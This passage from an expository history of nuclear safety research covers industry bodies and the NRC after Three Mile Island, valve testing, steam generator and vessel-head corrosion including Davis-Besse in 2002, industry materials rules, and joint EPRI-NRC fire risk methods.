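The reconstruction showed that proper use of the available water could have prevented damage to the core for up to two hours. It also showed that the operators had needed little information. Zebroski told the NRC that about 20 measurements described the whole accident, but the operators had faced them as single readings spread over 125 feet of control panel, and some were missing. NSAC therefore favored a small safety display with a few groups of five to eight signals each. Zebroski said that operators with the key readings in front of them could not have been so confused. John Ahearne, the NRC's chairman, added that they would also have needed to understand the display and to have had time to think. Zebroski disagreed and said there was "zero chance" that any of the four operators would have misread the accident.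 Ahearne's caution seems fair, since Zebroski was making a claim about people based on a study that had set psychology aside. The case for a simpler display is still strong. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky had found more than 1,000 alarms at another plant, Crystal River in Florida.

NSAC was too confident about the state of the core. In June 1980, EPRI Journal said that the accident was "now fully understood", described damage to the metal cladding around the fuel, and said that there had been ample time and means to prevent a meltdown. But the uranium fuel had also partly melted, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, published by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. Engineers established this only later in the 1980s, when they could look inside the reactor. The industry had a strong interest in calling the matter settled, and its research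 body did so before anyone could see the core.

### Reading every plant's reports

NSAC then took on the job that had gone undone after Davis-Besse. Its contractors read all the reports that plants sent to the NRC and picked out the few that might matter at other reactors. Some utilities also agreed to send in events that they did not have to report. Layman, NSAC's engineering manager, told the NRC that the screening had turned up four kinds of event that recurred often enough to need deeper study:

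- loss of power to instruments and controls
- sudden overcooling of the reactor
- relief and safety valves that opened by mistake or stuck
- failures in emergency cooling

NSAC set up a computer messaging system called Notepad, an early form of online forum, to spread the results. By June 1980, about 200 people at 39 utilities and three service companies were using it through terminals that cost about $1,500 and plugged into a telephone. In Layman's example, an engineer who found a cracked turbine blade asked whether anyone else had seen one and had answers within an hour. Notepad addressed the problem of 1977 more directly than any laboratory work could have.

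The first large test came in February 1980, when Crystal River lost power to some of its instruments. The reactor shut down and spilled 43,000 gallons of slightly radioactive water into the containment building, but the fuel was undamaged. An NSAC team arrived within 20 hours, stayed a week, and had a preliminary report ready in 14 days. Notepad worked badly from the site, first because of a broken wire in the terminal and then because of the local telephone service, so the utility's head office had to relay messages.

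The commissioners asked who would see such reports. NSAC sent each one to the utility concerned and, in most cases, to all the other members, which the utility could not prevent. But the utility decided whether to give its report to the NRC or the public. Zebroski conceded that NRC inspectors could read anything in a plant's files, so withholding a report would mostly delay disclosure. He said the delay was valuable to utilities because they could prepare a response before the findings reached the newspapers. A federal rule required companies to report serious defects, but EPRI's lawyers held that it did not apply to a research organization. That left the duty with each utility that received a report, and Lee expected utilities to reach different decisions.

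NSAC also argued the utilities' case to the regulator. After the accident, the NRC proposed more than 200 new requirements without ranking them by value. NSAC joined other industry groups in a workshop that scored them by safety benefit, cost and possible side effects, and the NRC used the results in its review. When the NRC feared that a steam pipe might suddenly break in two and damage safety equipment, NSAC presented data showing that pipes of the required quality would leak first, leaving time to shut down. The ranking was useful because a plant cannot make 200 changes at once. But the staff who looked for dangers were also telling the regulator which rules the industry could do without, and they worked for the companies that would have to pay to follow those rules. Zebroski said that some people saw NSAC as a creature of the utilities, while some utilities saw it as another regulator.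 He thought that roughly equal complaints from both sides would mean it was in the right place.

### Testing the valves

The NRC wrote to all operating plants in September 1979, requiring tests to show that relief and safety valves would work in accidents. Pressurized water reactors, the type at Three Mile Island, hold their cooling water at about 2,200 pounds per square inch (psi) to stop it from boiling. Two kinds of valve protect the system. A relief valve opens on an electrical signal, and operators can close a block valve behind it if it sticks open. Safety valves are larger, open against a spring at a higher pressure, and have no block valve. Both might have to pass water as well as steam during an accident.

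In December 1979, 41 utilities that owned or planned such reactors agreed to have EPRI test the valves for all of them. In July 1981 the owners estimated the cost at more than $20 million, which averages about $500,000 per utility. No rig in the country could test large safety valves over the full range of conditions, so EPRI had one built at Combustion Engineering in Connecticut. EPRI tested relief valves at a coal-fired power station in North Carolina and at Wyle Laboratories in California.

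EPRI chose a representative sample of valves to test because testing every model would have taken far longer. According to MPR Associates' *PWR safety and relief valve test program*, EPRI selected ten relief valves and nine safety valves, and each manufacturer certified that the sample represented its products. Three of the safety valve models were counted twice because they came with two kinds of internal parts. EPRI's final report covers 17 valves. Seven were safety valves, according to *Full scale pressurized water reactor safety valve test results*, so all ten relief valves were included.

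The test conditions included steam, hot water, cooler water, and a change from steam to water while the valve was open. Some plants keep a plug of cool water in the pipe in front of a valve to stop steam from leaking through, so for these EPRI sent cool water through the valve first and water at about 650°F immediately after. The interim results for one Dresser relief valve show why this mattered. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island had the same type.

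| Tests of the Dresser relief valve, to June 1981 | Opened on command | Closed on command |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, at the coal plant | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Steam and water, first Wyle series | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Steam, water, and steam changing to water, second Wyle series | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Cooler water followed by hot water, second Wyle series | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

In the last group, the valve closed two seconds late when the first water was at 321°F, and took about 70 seconds to close when it was at 105°F. In a similar test at 103°F, the engineers cut off the flow after 40 seconds with the valve still open. A Target Rock valve closed 12 seconds late under similar conditions. The NRC (1981) saw no significant safety concern, because the valves had eventually closed and showed no damage that would affect how they worked. Moreover, the pipes leading to the relief valves at Three Mile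 Island's undamaged reactor held no cool water. The tests did not explain the accident, because the valve in the accident had opened on steam, and the Dresser valve closed every time it was tested on steam.

The safety valves gave more trouble. On 3 June 1981, engineers tested a Dresser safety valve with steam at the end of a long inlet pipe. It chattered, slamming open and shut, for most of two minutes, and several internal parts were damaged. It was set to open at about 2,480 psi and should have closed not far below that, but it stayed open until the pressure had fallen to 2,000 psi. Frank Cherny's *Summary July 17, 1981 Meeting with EPRI and PWR Utilities* (1981) gives EPRI's explanation that pressure waves were probably running back and forth in the long pipe, and the valve reacted fast enough to move with them. A second Dresser model on a short, straight pipe did much better, though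 only after engineers had repositioned its adjusting rings, which control how it opens and closes.

The utilities responded by raising the planned number of safety valve tests from 60 to between 90 and 140, and NRC staff recommended moving the deadline from October 1981 to July 1982. EPRI sent the NRC results every week, before it had finished analyzing them. The NRC warned other plants about the Dresser valve in September. A licensing board that was considering whether to restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island learned of the failed test from papers in another plant's case, and demanded an explanation. NRC staff answered that the valve had opened only 65 percent of the way in the worst test. If flow fell in proportion, they calculated, the plant's valves could still release 405,000 pounds of steam an hour, more than the 345,000 it needed.

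The owners did resist further testing of block valves. The NRC also wanted proof that these valves would close, and EPRI had tested seven of the roughly 15 models in use. According to Cherny, the owners saw no need for EPRI to test more, partly because their safety analyses did not rely on block valves. This argument was weak so soon after an accident in which closing a block valve had stopped the leak. The NRC then pressed individual plants. The owner of Fort Calhoun in Nebraska, whose block valves EPRI had not tested, had to promise a test of an identical valve and adjusted the switches on its existing valves in the meantime.

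Each utility had to show that the results applied to its own plant, which could take years. Yuan and Nalezny (1987), in *TMI Action--NUREG-0737 (II.D.1) Relief and Safety Valve Testing*, reviewed the case of the Surry plant in Virginia for the NRC. EPRI had not tested Surry's safety valve, so the owner relied on EPRI's tests of a smaller and a larger valve of similar design from the same manufacturer, Crosby. The owner filed its case in July 1982 and finished answering two rounds of NRC questions in February 1986. It also had to calculate the effects of a break in a main feedwater pipe, an accident that the plant's original license had not required it to consider. Yuan and Nalezny accepted the case.

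Some of the changes at plants were to valve settings. E. P. Rahe of Westinghouse wrote that both Dresser safety valves eventually passed their rated flow of steam, one after several ring adjustments, and that Westinghouse was working with Dresser to confirm the ring positions on models EPRI had not tested. The NRC's *Relief Valve Reliability* reports that NRC staff later found most pressurizer safety valves drifted by more than the permitted 1 percent from their set opening pressure. A short series of accident tests could not have shown this drift, which occurred in service.

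The valve program is good evidence that an industry can run honest safety tests, but the NRC had a large part in that. It chose the question, saw the results as they came in and judged whether each plant had answered it. The NRC also saved money, because the industry's tests covered most of the valve research that the NRC's *Task IID Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements* had planned.

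### What went to INPO

The utilities announced in June 1979 that they would also create INPO to inspect and rate plants. They asked Chauncey Starr, by then EPRI's vice chairman, to draw up the plan. INPO was based in Atlanta under Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine. Its 1980 budget was $11 million, and it expected to employ about 200 professionals, four times NSAC's staff.

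By June 1980, NSAC and INPO had divided the event reports between them. NSAC examined the physics, instruments and equipment, while INPO examined procedures, training and operators' actions. They sent joint teams to serious events. INPO then issued the final recommendations and checked that plants had acted on them, and NSAC advised it on whether a plant's response was technically adequate. INPO did the follow-up because it planned to visit each plant about once a year, which NSAC did not have the staff to do. INPO later took over the screening of event reports altogether.

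Splitting the work caused problems. Layman admitted that a plant's operation could not be separated from its systems, and NSAC and INPO had to talk every day. Ahearne asked several times during the 1980 briefing which of them would publish the final report on an event. This raises the question of why the utilities did not give the inspections to EPRI, which was already at work and whose vice chairman was designing the new institute.

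Lewis explained to the NRC that INPO would concentrate on operations and NSAC on engineering. That is true, since judging a control room crew takes different experience from testing a valve, but there were probably other reasons. The public could ask for EPRI's technical information, so a utility would have been reluctant to let EPRI inspectors write frankly about its failings. EPRI's dues were also voluntary, and many of its members owned no reactor. If EPRI had graded some of its members, they would have had a reason to leave or to stop sharing the records its researchers needed.

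## Cracking in reactor metals and the Davis-Besse corrosion of 2002

Corrosion brought some nuclear utilities together two years before the Three Mile Island accident, because it was ruining equipment they had expected to last for most of a plant's life. The accident then frightened every nuclear utility into paying for research within weeks.

### Steam generators

In a pressurized water reactor, the water that cools the core runs through thousands of thin nickel-alloy tubes in a steam generator, a tall steel vessel, and boils a separate supply of water around them to drive the turbine. Owners expected steam generators to last 30 to 40 years. EPRI Journal (1984) reported that six plants had needed to replace 17 of them after less than ten years, at a cost of $200 million to $400 million per plant.

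Boiling leaves impurities behind, so although the water around the tubes was far purer than tap water, impurities could build up to 60,000 times their normal concentration in the narrow gaps where the tubes passed through their support plates. Even a saltwater leak of 0.005 gallons a minute in the condenser, which turns used steam back into water, would bring in about 1,000 pounds of impurities a year, according to a calculation in EPRI Journal (1976), though plants flushed much of this out again.

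Many plants had treated the water with phosphates, which thinned the tubes where sludge collected around them. From 1974 the owners switched to ammonia and hydrazine, but this led to a new problem called denting, which many plants discovered in 1975. The carbon steel support plates were corroding, and the corrosion products filled the gaps between the plates and the tubes, squeezing the tubes until some cracked.

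In 1976 denting forced plants to shut down, and the next year utilities formed the Steam Generator Owners Group, one of the separately financed groups through which reactor owners paid for work on shared problems. EPRI managed the research through a special project office, and the vendors agreed to share the costs. Wichman's record of a meeting with the NRC, *Meeting with Steam Generator Owners Group* (1982), gives a budget of $37.9 million from the group and $16.1 million from EPRI for 1977 to 1982. Before 1977, EPRI had been spending $2 million to $3 million a year on the subject.

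Only 16 of the 30 American utilities that ran pressurized water reactors had joined the group by 1982. The other 14 did not pay, but the members stood to lose so much that the group could manage without their money. Preventing one plant from having to replace its steam generators would have saved several times the cost of the whole program.

The research traced denting to chlorides and oxygen that leaked in through the condenser and other parts of the system. The group's 1982 water chemistry guidelines set limits on impurities, and utilities replaced condenser tubes, sealed air leaks and installed filters. At the Salem plant in New Jersey, denting had affected more than 40 percent of the places where tubes met their supports by 1979, before better water control stopped it. Across the industry, denting caused more than 90 percent of tube plugging in 1977 and less than 10 percent in 1981, according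 to EPRI Journal. Nuclear Engineering International, using EPRI's later database, reported that denting's share of repairs fell from over 80 percent to under 4 percent by the end of 1982.

Many tubes were still unhealthy despite the falling share. As denting declined, stress corrosion cracking, in which metal under tension cracks in a corrosive environment, became the main problem. The owners group had solved the problem it was formed to solve, and a second group took up the cracking in 1983. By the middle of 2000, 57 plants worldwide had replaced their steam generators. Neither group needed power to enforce its advice, because a utility that ignored it damaged its own equipment and paid for the repairs.

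### Core shrouds, and how an EPRI report becomes binding

A boiling water reactor has no steam generator, because the water boils in the reactor vessel. A stainless steel cylinder called the core shroud surrounds the fuel, holds it in position and directs the flow of water. Inspectors found cracks along the shroud's welds at an overseas reactor in 1990 and in American plants in 1993 and 1994. Badly cracked parts might fail together in an earthquake or a large pipe break. A study for the NRC later estimated that neglected cracking of this kind could raise the frequency of core damage by five in a million per reactor-year or more, which is one additional accident in every 200,000 years of reactor operation at the low end.

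Utilities formed the Boiling Water Reactor Vessel and Internals Project at EPRI in June 1994. The NRC's *Status Report* (1996) records that the agency demanded information about shrouds from every owner the following month. All the American owners of boiling water reactors joined the project, a larger share than had joined the steam generator group. They had more to fear from the regulator than the steam generator owners had, and an inspection method that the NRC had already accepted would spare each of them from defending its own.

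An EPRI report has no legal force when it is published but acquires some in stages, and the shroud guidelines were among the first reports to do so. The project sent the guidelines to the NRC in November 1994 and a companion report on the accuracy of inspection methods in April 1995. NRC staff reviewed both with help from Brookhaven National Laboratory and issued a safety evaluation in June 1995, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation of BWR Vessel and Internals Project*. After such an evaluation, EPRI reissues the report with the evaluation included and the letter A added to the report number.

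In 1997 the utilities committed in writing to the NRC to follow the project's guidelines. EPRI's *BWRVIP-94, Revision 4* (2020), which sets out the current rules, gives a plant two refueling outages to adopt new guidance and carry out the first inspections. A plant may adopt stricter guidance at once, but if a revision relaxes something the NRC has approved, the plant must normally wait for the NRC to approve the change. The project may decide under an agreed screening procedure that a revision does not need NRC review, and it reports those decisions to the NRC each year. A utility that departs from important guidance must tell the NRC within 45 days, but it needs permission only if another commitment requires it.

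An owner who wants to run a reactor beyond its 40-year license must show that it can manage aging parts. The NRC's guidance for these renewals, which EPRI's *XI.M9 (NUREG-2191 R0)* reproduces, relies on the project's approved reports for inspection and repair. Once an owner writes those reports into its renewal application, the industry body's recommendations become conditions for running the plant.

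Under this arrangement, the NRC gets inspections that it might have needed years to require by regulation, and the utilities get rules written by people who know their plants. The arrangement depends on the NRC reviewing closely enough to find mistakes in the industry's work. The history of cracking in the other type of reactor shows what can happen when that review fails.

### Ranking reactor heads by temperature

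The lid of a pressurized water reactor, called the vessel head, is a dome of carbon steel more than six inches thick. Control rods enter through nozzles, about 69 in a typical Babcock & Wilcox reactor. Each nozzle is a tube about 4 inches across, made of Alloy 600, the nickel alloy that had cracked in steam generators. A crack along the length of a nozzle can leak, but one around its circumference is more dangerous because the nozzle could break off and let cooling water escape through the hole.

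French operators found a cracked nozzle at the Bugey plant in 1991, and American owners groups then assessed their own plants. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* later reviewed the groups' conclusions that cracks along a nozzle were not very dangerous, that cracks around it were improbable, and that if leaking water began to corrode the steel head, inspectors would notice long before the head became unsafe. The NRC broadly agreed in November 1993, though it reserved judgment on cracks around the nozzle.

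In the spring of 2001, inspectors at Unit 3 of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found several nozzles with extensive cracks of the kind thought improbable. The industry then needed to know which plants to inspect first. The job of working that out went to EPRI's Materials Reliability Program, which works on metal in pressurized water reactors.

Its ranking rested on the fact that this kind of cracking starts sooner in hotter metal. The program converted each plant's operating time into the time that would have done the same damage at 600°F:

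equivalent years = years at full power × exp[−(Q/R)(1/T − 1/Tref)]

This is the Arrhenius equation, which chemists use to describe how reactions speed up with heat. Q is the activation energy, which measures how strongly the process depends on temperature. The program used 50 kilocalories per mole. R is the gas constant, 0.001103 in matching units. T is the head temperature and Tref is 600°F, both converted to the Rankine scale by adding 459.67 to the Fahrenheit temperature.

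Davis-Besse's head ran at about 605°F, or 1,064.67 on that scale, against 1,059.67 for the reference. The difference between 1/T and 1/Tref is −0.00000443, and Q/R is about 45,330. Multiplying them and reversing the sign gives 0.201, and exp(0.201) is 1.22. Each year at 605°F therefore counts as 1.22 years. Small differences in temperature add up:

| Head temperature | One year counts as | 15 years at full power count as |
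|---|---|---|
| 560°F | 0.19 years | 2.8 years |
| 580°F | 0.44 years | 6.6 years |
| 600°F | 1.00 year | 15.0 years |
| 605°F | 1.22 years | 18.3 years |

The program compared each plant's total with Oconee Unit 3's total at the time its cracks were discovered. It ranked every Babcock & Wilcox plant, including Davis-Besse in Ohio, as highly susceptible. By the end of November 2001, inspections had found cracked nozzles at all the Babcock & Wilcox plants except Davis-Besse, and cracks running around the nozzles at all but one of those.

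The formula uses only time and temperature, so two reactor heads with the same history get the same score even if one has poorer metal or more stress left in its welds. That was acceptable for deciding which plants to inspect first, but it makes a low score a less safe reason to skip an inspection.

### A football-sized hole

Davis-Besse was the plant where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977. In August 2001 the NRC asked plants highly susceptible to cracking to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for the plant's refueling outage at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down.

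The NRC never issued the order. FirstEnergy supplied more information, and the two sides agreed on a 16 February shutdown, with some extra precautions in the meantime. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, an antinuclear group, pointed out in its account of the decision that every similar American plant had already found cracks.

The inspection found cracks in several nozzles, some of them all the way through the nozzle wall. While a contractor was repairing nozzle 3, the nozzle tipped sideways, which the surrounding steel should have made impossible. On 5 March 2002, workers found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches next to the nozzle. It went through all 6.63 inches of carbon steel, so only the stainless steel lining, which its designers had meant only to prevent rust, had been holding back water at about 2,150 pounds per square inch.

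The water in such a reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. A long crack in nozzle 3 had let this water leak onto the head. If the lining had burst, the plant would have lost cooling water through a hole in the top of the reactor, and its emergency systems would have had to keep the core covered. A summary written for the Energy Department, *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, called the incident a near miss and noted that the workers had found the cavity by chance.

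### What the research got wrong, and what people failed to do

The 1993 assessments underestimated cracks around the nozzle, as Oconee showed. They also relied on inspectors to see a leak before it did much damage. This was a poor assumption at Davis-Besse, where joints above the head had leaked for years and covered parts of it with boric acid. A new leak from a nozzle was hard to pick out among the old deposits.

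The industry and the NRC tolerated these deposits because they expected escaping water to flash into steam and leave dry crystals, which barely corrode steel. But tests that imitated a leaking nozzle had shown that wet boric acid could corrode steel by up to about 4 inches a year, even when the leak was too small for a plant's instruments to measure. At that rate the acid could get through the Davis-Besse head in about 20 months, and the plant's refueling outages of April 2000 and February 2002 were 22 months apart. The damage there probably took longer, but inspecting the head at every outage would not have guaranteed protection.

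The knowledge needed to doubt the 1993 conclusion existed well before 2002. In 1995 EPRI published a guidebook on boric acid corrosion that combined laboratory results with plant experience. The NRC task force found that the test results were known within the agency but that few of its staff recognized them. It also found that plants, including Davis-Besse, had repeatedly underestimated how fast known leaks were corroding steel. In 1998 boric acid corroded the fasteners on a valve at Davis-Besse.

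The task force concluded that the event could have been prevented. It blamed the NRC, the plant and the industry for not following up on past experience. It also blamed the plant for neglecting safety problems and the NRC for failing to put together what it knew about the plant. FirstEnergy had not run an effective program against boric acid corrosion and had treated symptoms in order to protect production. The NRC's senior inspector at the site learned of the deposits on the head in the spring of 2000 but did not tell his supervisor or investigate further. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*, senior managers accepted all but two of the 51 recommendations.

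The NRC's inspector general found that the staff had considered what an early shutdown would cost FirstEnergy when they decided to let the plant run until February. Slides by NIRS quote his finding that the agency had set an "unreasonably high burden of requiring absolute proof of a safety problem" before it would act. Congress's auditors reported in 2004 that the NRC had no specific guidance for deciding when to shut a plant down.

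FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC. In January 2006 its nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, and acknowledged that employees had made false statements while arguing for the later inspection date. This slightly weakens the case against the NRC's staff, who had relied on bad information. But they had drafted a shutdown order despite that information, and the cracks at similar plants were strong evidence by themselves.

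EPRI's record here was better than the rest of the industry's. Its ranking identified Davis-Besse as a likely place for cracks, and the plant had them. The false reassurance of 1993 came from the owners groups, which represented EPRI's members. It was more a prediction that people at dozens of plants would inspect carefully and clean up what they found than a finding about metal, and nobody tested that prediction. The task force criticized the NRC for accepting the industry's position without verifying key assumptions, including this one, which the NRC's own inspectors could have checked.

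The case also showed that EPRI could tell Davis-Besse it was likely to have cracks but could not make it inspect for them. This lack of authority had mattered less in the steam generator program, because a utility that neglected its water chemistry soon had to plug tubes. But neglecting boric acid on the vessel head saved a utility money, perhaps for years, while the risk fell partly on its neighbors.

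### The NRC's order and the industry's rule

On 11 February 2003 the NRC ordered all owners of pressurized water reactors to inspect their vessel heads, on a schedule set by the industry's formula. Plants with more than 12 equivalent years, and any that had already found cracks or leaks, had to examine the bare metal of the head and test every nozzle at each refueling outage. Plants with fewer than 8 could do so less often. EPRI's ranking was originally a way to decide which plants to inspect first. The order made it part of a legal requirement that did not depend on promises from the utilities.

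The industry was working on its own rule. Davis-Besse had cost more than $500 million, and a new head for any other plant cost $60 million to $100 million. In August 2002 the utilities' chief nuclear officers, who vote on joint policy through the Nuclear Energy Institute, told the industry to assess its materials programs. The assessment found that the programs had no common direction, too little participation, and no way to enforce their guidance or check that plants followed it, according to *NEI 03-08 Industry Materials Initiative*, an EPRI presentation to the NRC (Malikowski, 2025).

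In May 2003 the chief nuclear officers voted unanimously for a new policy, known by its document number, NEI 03-08. It took effect in January 2004. Each company must fund the materials programs, most of which EPRI runs, share what it learns about its own plants, and follow their guidance according to its class:

| Class of guidance | When it applies | What a utility must do to depart from it |
|---|---|---|
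| Mandatory | Substantial effect on safety; every plant it fits | Write a justification, get a senior executive's approval and the agreement of an independent materials expert |
| Needed | Moderate risk or a large cost to the industry; other methods are acceptable | Write a justification and get a senior executive's approval |
| Good practice | Expected to help operations or reliability | Nothing |

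A utility must send its justification for a departure to the relevant EPRI program within 45 days and notify the NRC at about the same time. Other utilities' engineers and EPRI staff then review the justification in general terms, but they do not approve or reject it. If they find it technically weak, they tell the utility and an oversight committee of executives. The policy has force because executives must sign their names to a departure that their peers and the regulator will read. No regulator can fine a company for breaking the policy itself, since it is an agreement among companies.

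Malikowski counts it as a success that since 2004 the NRC has issued no orders or bulletins on materials problems, and only one general letter, about the timetable for a change already agreed. This is some evidence of improvement, because the NRC issued a run of such documents between 1997 and 2003, but the number would also fall if the regulator grew more trusting. EPRI Journal's *A Strategic Plan to Improve Management of Materials Aging* (2018) quotes Robin Dyle, an EPRI engineer, saying that there are now far fewer surprises, but gives no count.

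The surprises it does describe were found in a better way than the one at Davis-Besse. Inspectors of core shrouds had missed cracks that ran across the welds because their methods were designed to find cracks parallel to them. EPRI asked every owner of a boiling water reactor to look again with suitable methods, and concluded from the results that the cracks were probably not a serious problem. When a few pressurized water reactors turned out to have more cracked bolts around the core than expected, EPRI tightened the inspection rules for the others.

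Davis-Besse's replacement head, built for a plant in Michigan that was never finished, also had Alloy 600 nozzles, and in 2010 inspectors found cracks in these too. The plant had restarted only in 2004, so the head could not have accumulated more than about 7.3 equivalent years. The 2003 order had put plants with fewer than 8 in its lowest group, so the ranking formula did not account for whatever made these nozzles crack early. Regular inspections found the cracks before the acid had seriously damaged the steel.

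The NRC has since come to rely on the industry's policy instead of writing its own rules. In 2023, after French operators found stress corrosion cracking in stainless steel pipes, the NRC considered requiring new inspections at American plants. It decided not to, partly because an EPRI program had already told utilities to inspect the most susceptible places. That instruction is classed as "needed", so a utility can depart from it with the signature of one of its own executives, as long as it tells the NRC. The NEI now cites the same policy as evidence that the NRC's nearly twenty-year-old estimates of how often large pipes break still hold. If the NRC accepts that argument, the case for the plants' safety will depend partly on utilities complying with their own agreement.

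## Research shared with the regulator: fire risk and core-melt models

When the NRC evaluates an EPRI report, as it did with the core shroud guidelines, its staff read the industry's work and ask questions about it. They can check that work more thoroughly by doing their own research. The NRC's Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research pays for experiments and computer codes, and it shares some of this work with EPRI.

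### The memorandum of understanding

A regulator that does research with the industry it regulates may come to share the industry's view, or appear to. According to the NRC (1997), its staff had instructions to consider independence and public perception before agreeing to any cooperative research. The agency was already working with EPRI on how to cool molten reactor fuel, and that year it drafted a general agreement to cover such projects.

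EPRI and the NRC renewed the agreement in 2021. Under the NRC's *Memorandum of Understanding*, they may jointly gather data and check that the data are sound, but they may not draw joint conclusions. Each interprets the results separately, and only the NRC decides what they mean for its rules. EPRI may not act as an adviser to the NRC, and it needs written permission to publish any claim that the NRC endorses a joint project. Nothing that NRC staff agree to in a project binds the agency when it writes rules or licenses a plant.

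Suppose a joint test found that a type of cable fails at 330°C, and that a fire could heat such cables in one plant to 300°C. The NRC and the plant's owner both need to know the failure temperature, and paying for the test twice would be wasteful. But they may well disagree about whether a 30-degree margin is enough, because the owner would have to pay for a larger one. If NRC staff had already signed a joint report calling such margins ample, they would find it awkward to reject the owner's 30-degree margin.

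The head of the NRC's research office and EPRI's chief nuclear officer meet formally at least once a year, and an addendum sets out the scope of each program. The six addenda of 2021 ran until 30 September 2026, with an option to extend, and covered subjects from fire and aging metal to the use of artificial intelligence in nuclear plants. Either side can leave a program with 30 days' notice, but the other may continue the work and control any later findings, so EPRI cannot stop a line of research just by withdrawing.

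The NRC gets better access to EPRI's work than the public does. The data from a joint program stay private until both sides receive the final results, and neither side may publish them before then without written approval from both. Either may then give the results to anyone. EPRI can also lend the NRC proprietary reports that the agency must keep confidential, so the public can read a finished joint report but not always the EPRI material behind it.

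### How a risk assessment works

Much of the shared research concerns probabilistic risk assessment, which uses the failure rates of parts and people to estimate how often an accident will happen. EPRI and NRC's *Basics of Nuclear Power Plant Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2011), a set of slides for a course they taught together, covers the main steps.

Analysts first list the events that could start an accident, such as losing power from the grid. For each one they draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system or an operator could succeed or fail. To find the chance of failure at a branch, they draw a fault tree, which breaks a system down into pumps, valves and switches with known failure rates. They estimate human errors separately. Then they multiply the estimates along each path that ends in a damaged core and add up the results.

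Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses grid power once every 20 years, that its emergency generators all fail in 1 of every 1,000 such outages, and that operators then fail to restore power in time in 1 of every 10 cases. This sequence would damage the core 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.000005 times a year, or once every 200,000 years.

Multiplying the probabilities of separate failures gives the wrong answer if one cause can produce several of them. A fire can do this because the cables for two generators may run through the same room. In 1975 a worker's candle started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama that burned the cables for much of one reactor's emergency cooling equipment.

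### The joint fire method of 2005

After Browns Ferry, the NRC wrote detailed rules on matters such as the distance between cables. Since 2004 it has also let plants follow NFPA 805, a standard under which owners can justify their fire protection partly by calculating the risk. Owners needed an accepted way to do the calculation, and *EPRI/NRC-RES Fire PRA Methodology for Nuclear Power Facilities* (Nowlen, Najafi and colleagues, 2005) supplied one. The team came mainly from Sandia National Laboratories, a government laboratory that does much of the NRC's research, and the engineering company SAIC. EPRI and the NRC had agreed that each could keep its own view on any technical point they could not settle, but they reached consensus on everything in the report.

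The method has 16 tasks, which amount to the following steps:

1. Divide the plant into compartments, list the equipment needed to shut down safely, and trace where its cables run.
2. Estimate from past fires how often one will start in each compartment.
3. Drop the compartments where even a fire that destroyed everything would add little risk.
4. For the rest, calculate how fast a fire would grow and whether it would reach important cables before somebody put it out.
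5. Work out what the damaged circuits would do. A short circuit can open a valve or start a pump as well as disable it.
6. Estimate whether the operators would cope, perhaps with false readings on their instruments.
7. Combine the results and examine how uncertain they are.

For each possible fire, the calculation comes down to four factors:

core damage frequency = ignition frequency × severity factor × non-suppression probability × conditional core damage probability

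The severity factor is the share of fires big enough to spread damage. The non-suppression probability is the chance that nobody puts the fire out in time. The last factor is the chance that the plant then fails to keep its core cool. As an invented example, if a cabinet catches fire once in 10,000 years and the three factors are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, its fires would cause core damage once in 5 million years. A plant's assessment adds up the core-damage frequencies from many such fires.

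Utilities complained that the method overstated the risk. Where data were thin, EPRI and the NRC had chosen values meant to be at least as bad as the truth. If an analyst doubled each of the four factors to be safe, the result would be 16 times as high, and the cabinet would appear to damage the core once in about 300,000 years. Overstating fire risk can also make a plant less safe by drawing money away from other dangers. The utilities had a point, and the NRC's own policy was that risk estimates should be as realistic as practicable. But EPRI, the utilities' own research body, had helped write the method. In a 2010 supplement, the NRC and EPRI acknowledged that they had originally tested parts of the method but not the whole.

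The fire method also makes the rule against joint conclusions harder to follow. The NRC still decides alone whether a plant's calculated risk is acceptable, but that decision depends heavily on values it chose with EPRI.

### How much credit for early smoke detectors

Parts in an electrical cabinet often overheat slowly and give off smoke before they catch fire. An aspirating smoke detector uses a fan to draw air through pipes, from inside cabinets or across a room, to a sensitive central detector. If it is set up for very early warning, a technician should be able to reach the cabinet while the part is still smoldering. Several American plants had installed aspirating detectors by the mid-1990s, and many more became interested when they adopted NFPA 805, usually because they expected the detectors to lower their calculated risk.

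In March 2008 a task force of the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) proposed a way for plants to count these detectors in a risk assessment. EPRI and the NRC's research office began to work out guidance together, but EPRI published its own in December, before they had finished. The NRC never endorsed EPRI's report, but it used a modified version of EPRI's approach in the interim guidance it issued in November 2009.

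Taylor, Cooper and colleagues (2016) found in the NRC's later study, *Determining the Effectiveness, Limitations, and Operator Response for Very Early Warning Fire*, that the interim guidance was based on what vendors expected of the detectors and on performance goals in standards. The most important quantity is the share of serious fires that smolder long enough for a warning to help, and they described earlier estimates of it as mostly subjective.

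Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 cabinet fires would each grow large enough to threaten other equipment. If all of them smolder first, and the detector and the technician together stop 98 percent of those that do, two still grow that large, and the risk falls fiftyfold. If only half of them smolder first, 51 grow that large, and the risk falls by just under half. Even a perfect detector would leave 50. An optimistic guess about smoldering can therefore lower a utility's estimated risk far more than a better detector would.

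The NRC's licensing office asked for research in 2010, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran the tests. Its engineers compared five aspirating systems from three vendors, one especially sensitive conventional-style detector and two ordinary types. They gradually heated samples of wire, circuit boards and other parts over periods of about 15 minutes to four hours. They ran the tests in a small instrument cabinet, in large cabinets from a nuclear plant that was never finished, and in two rooms, the larger of 100 square meters.

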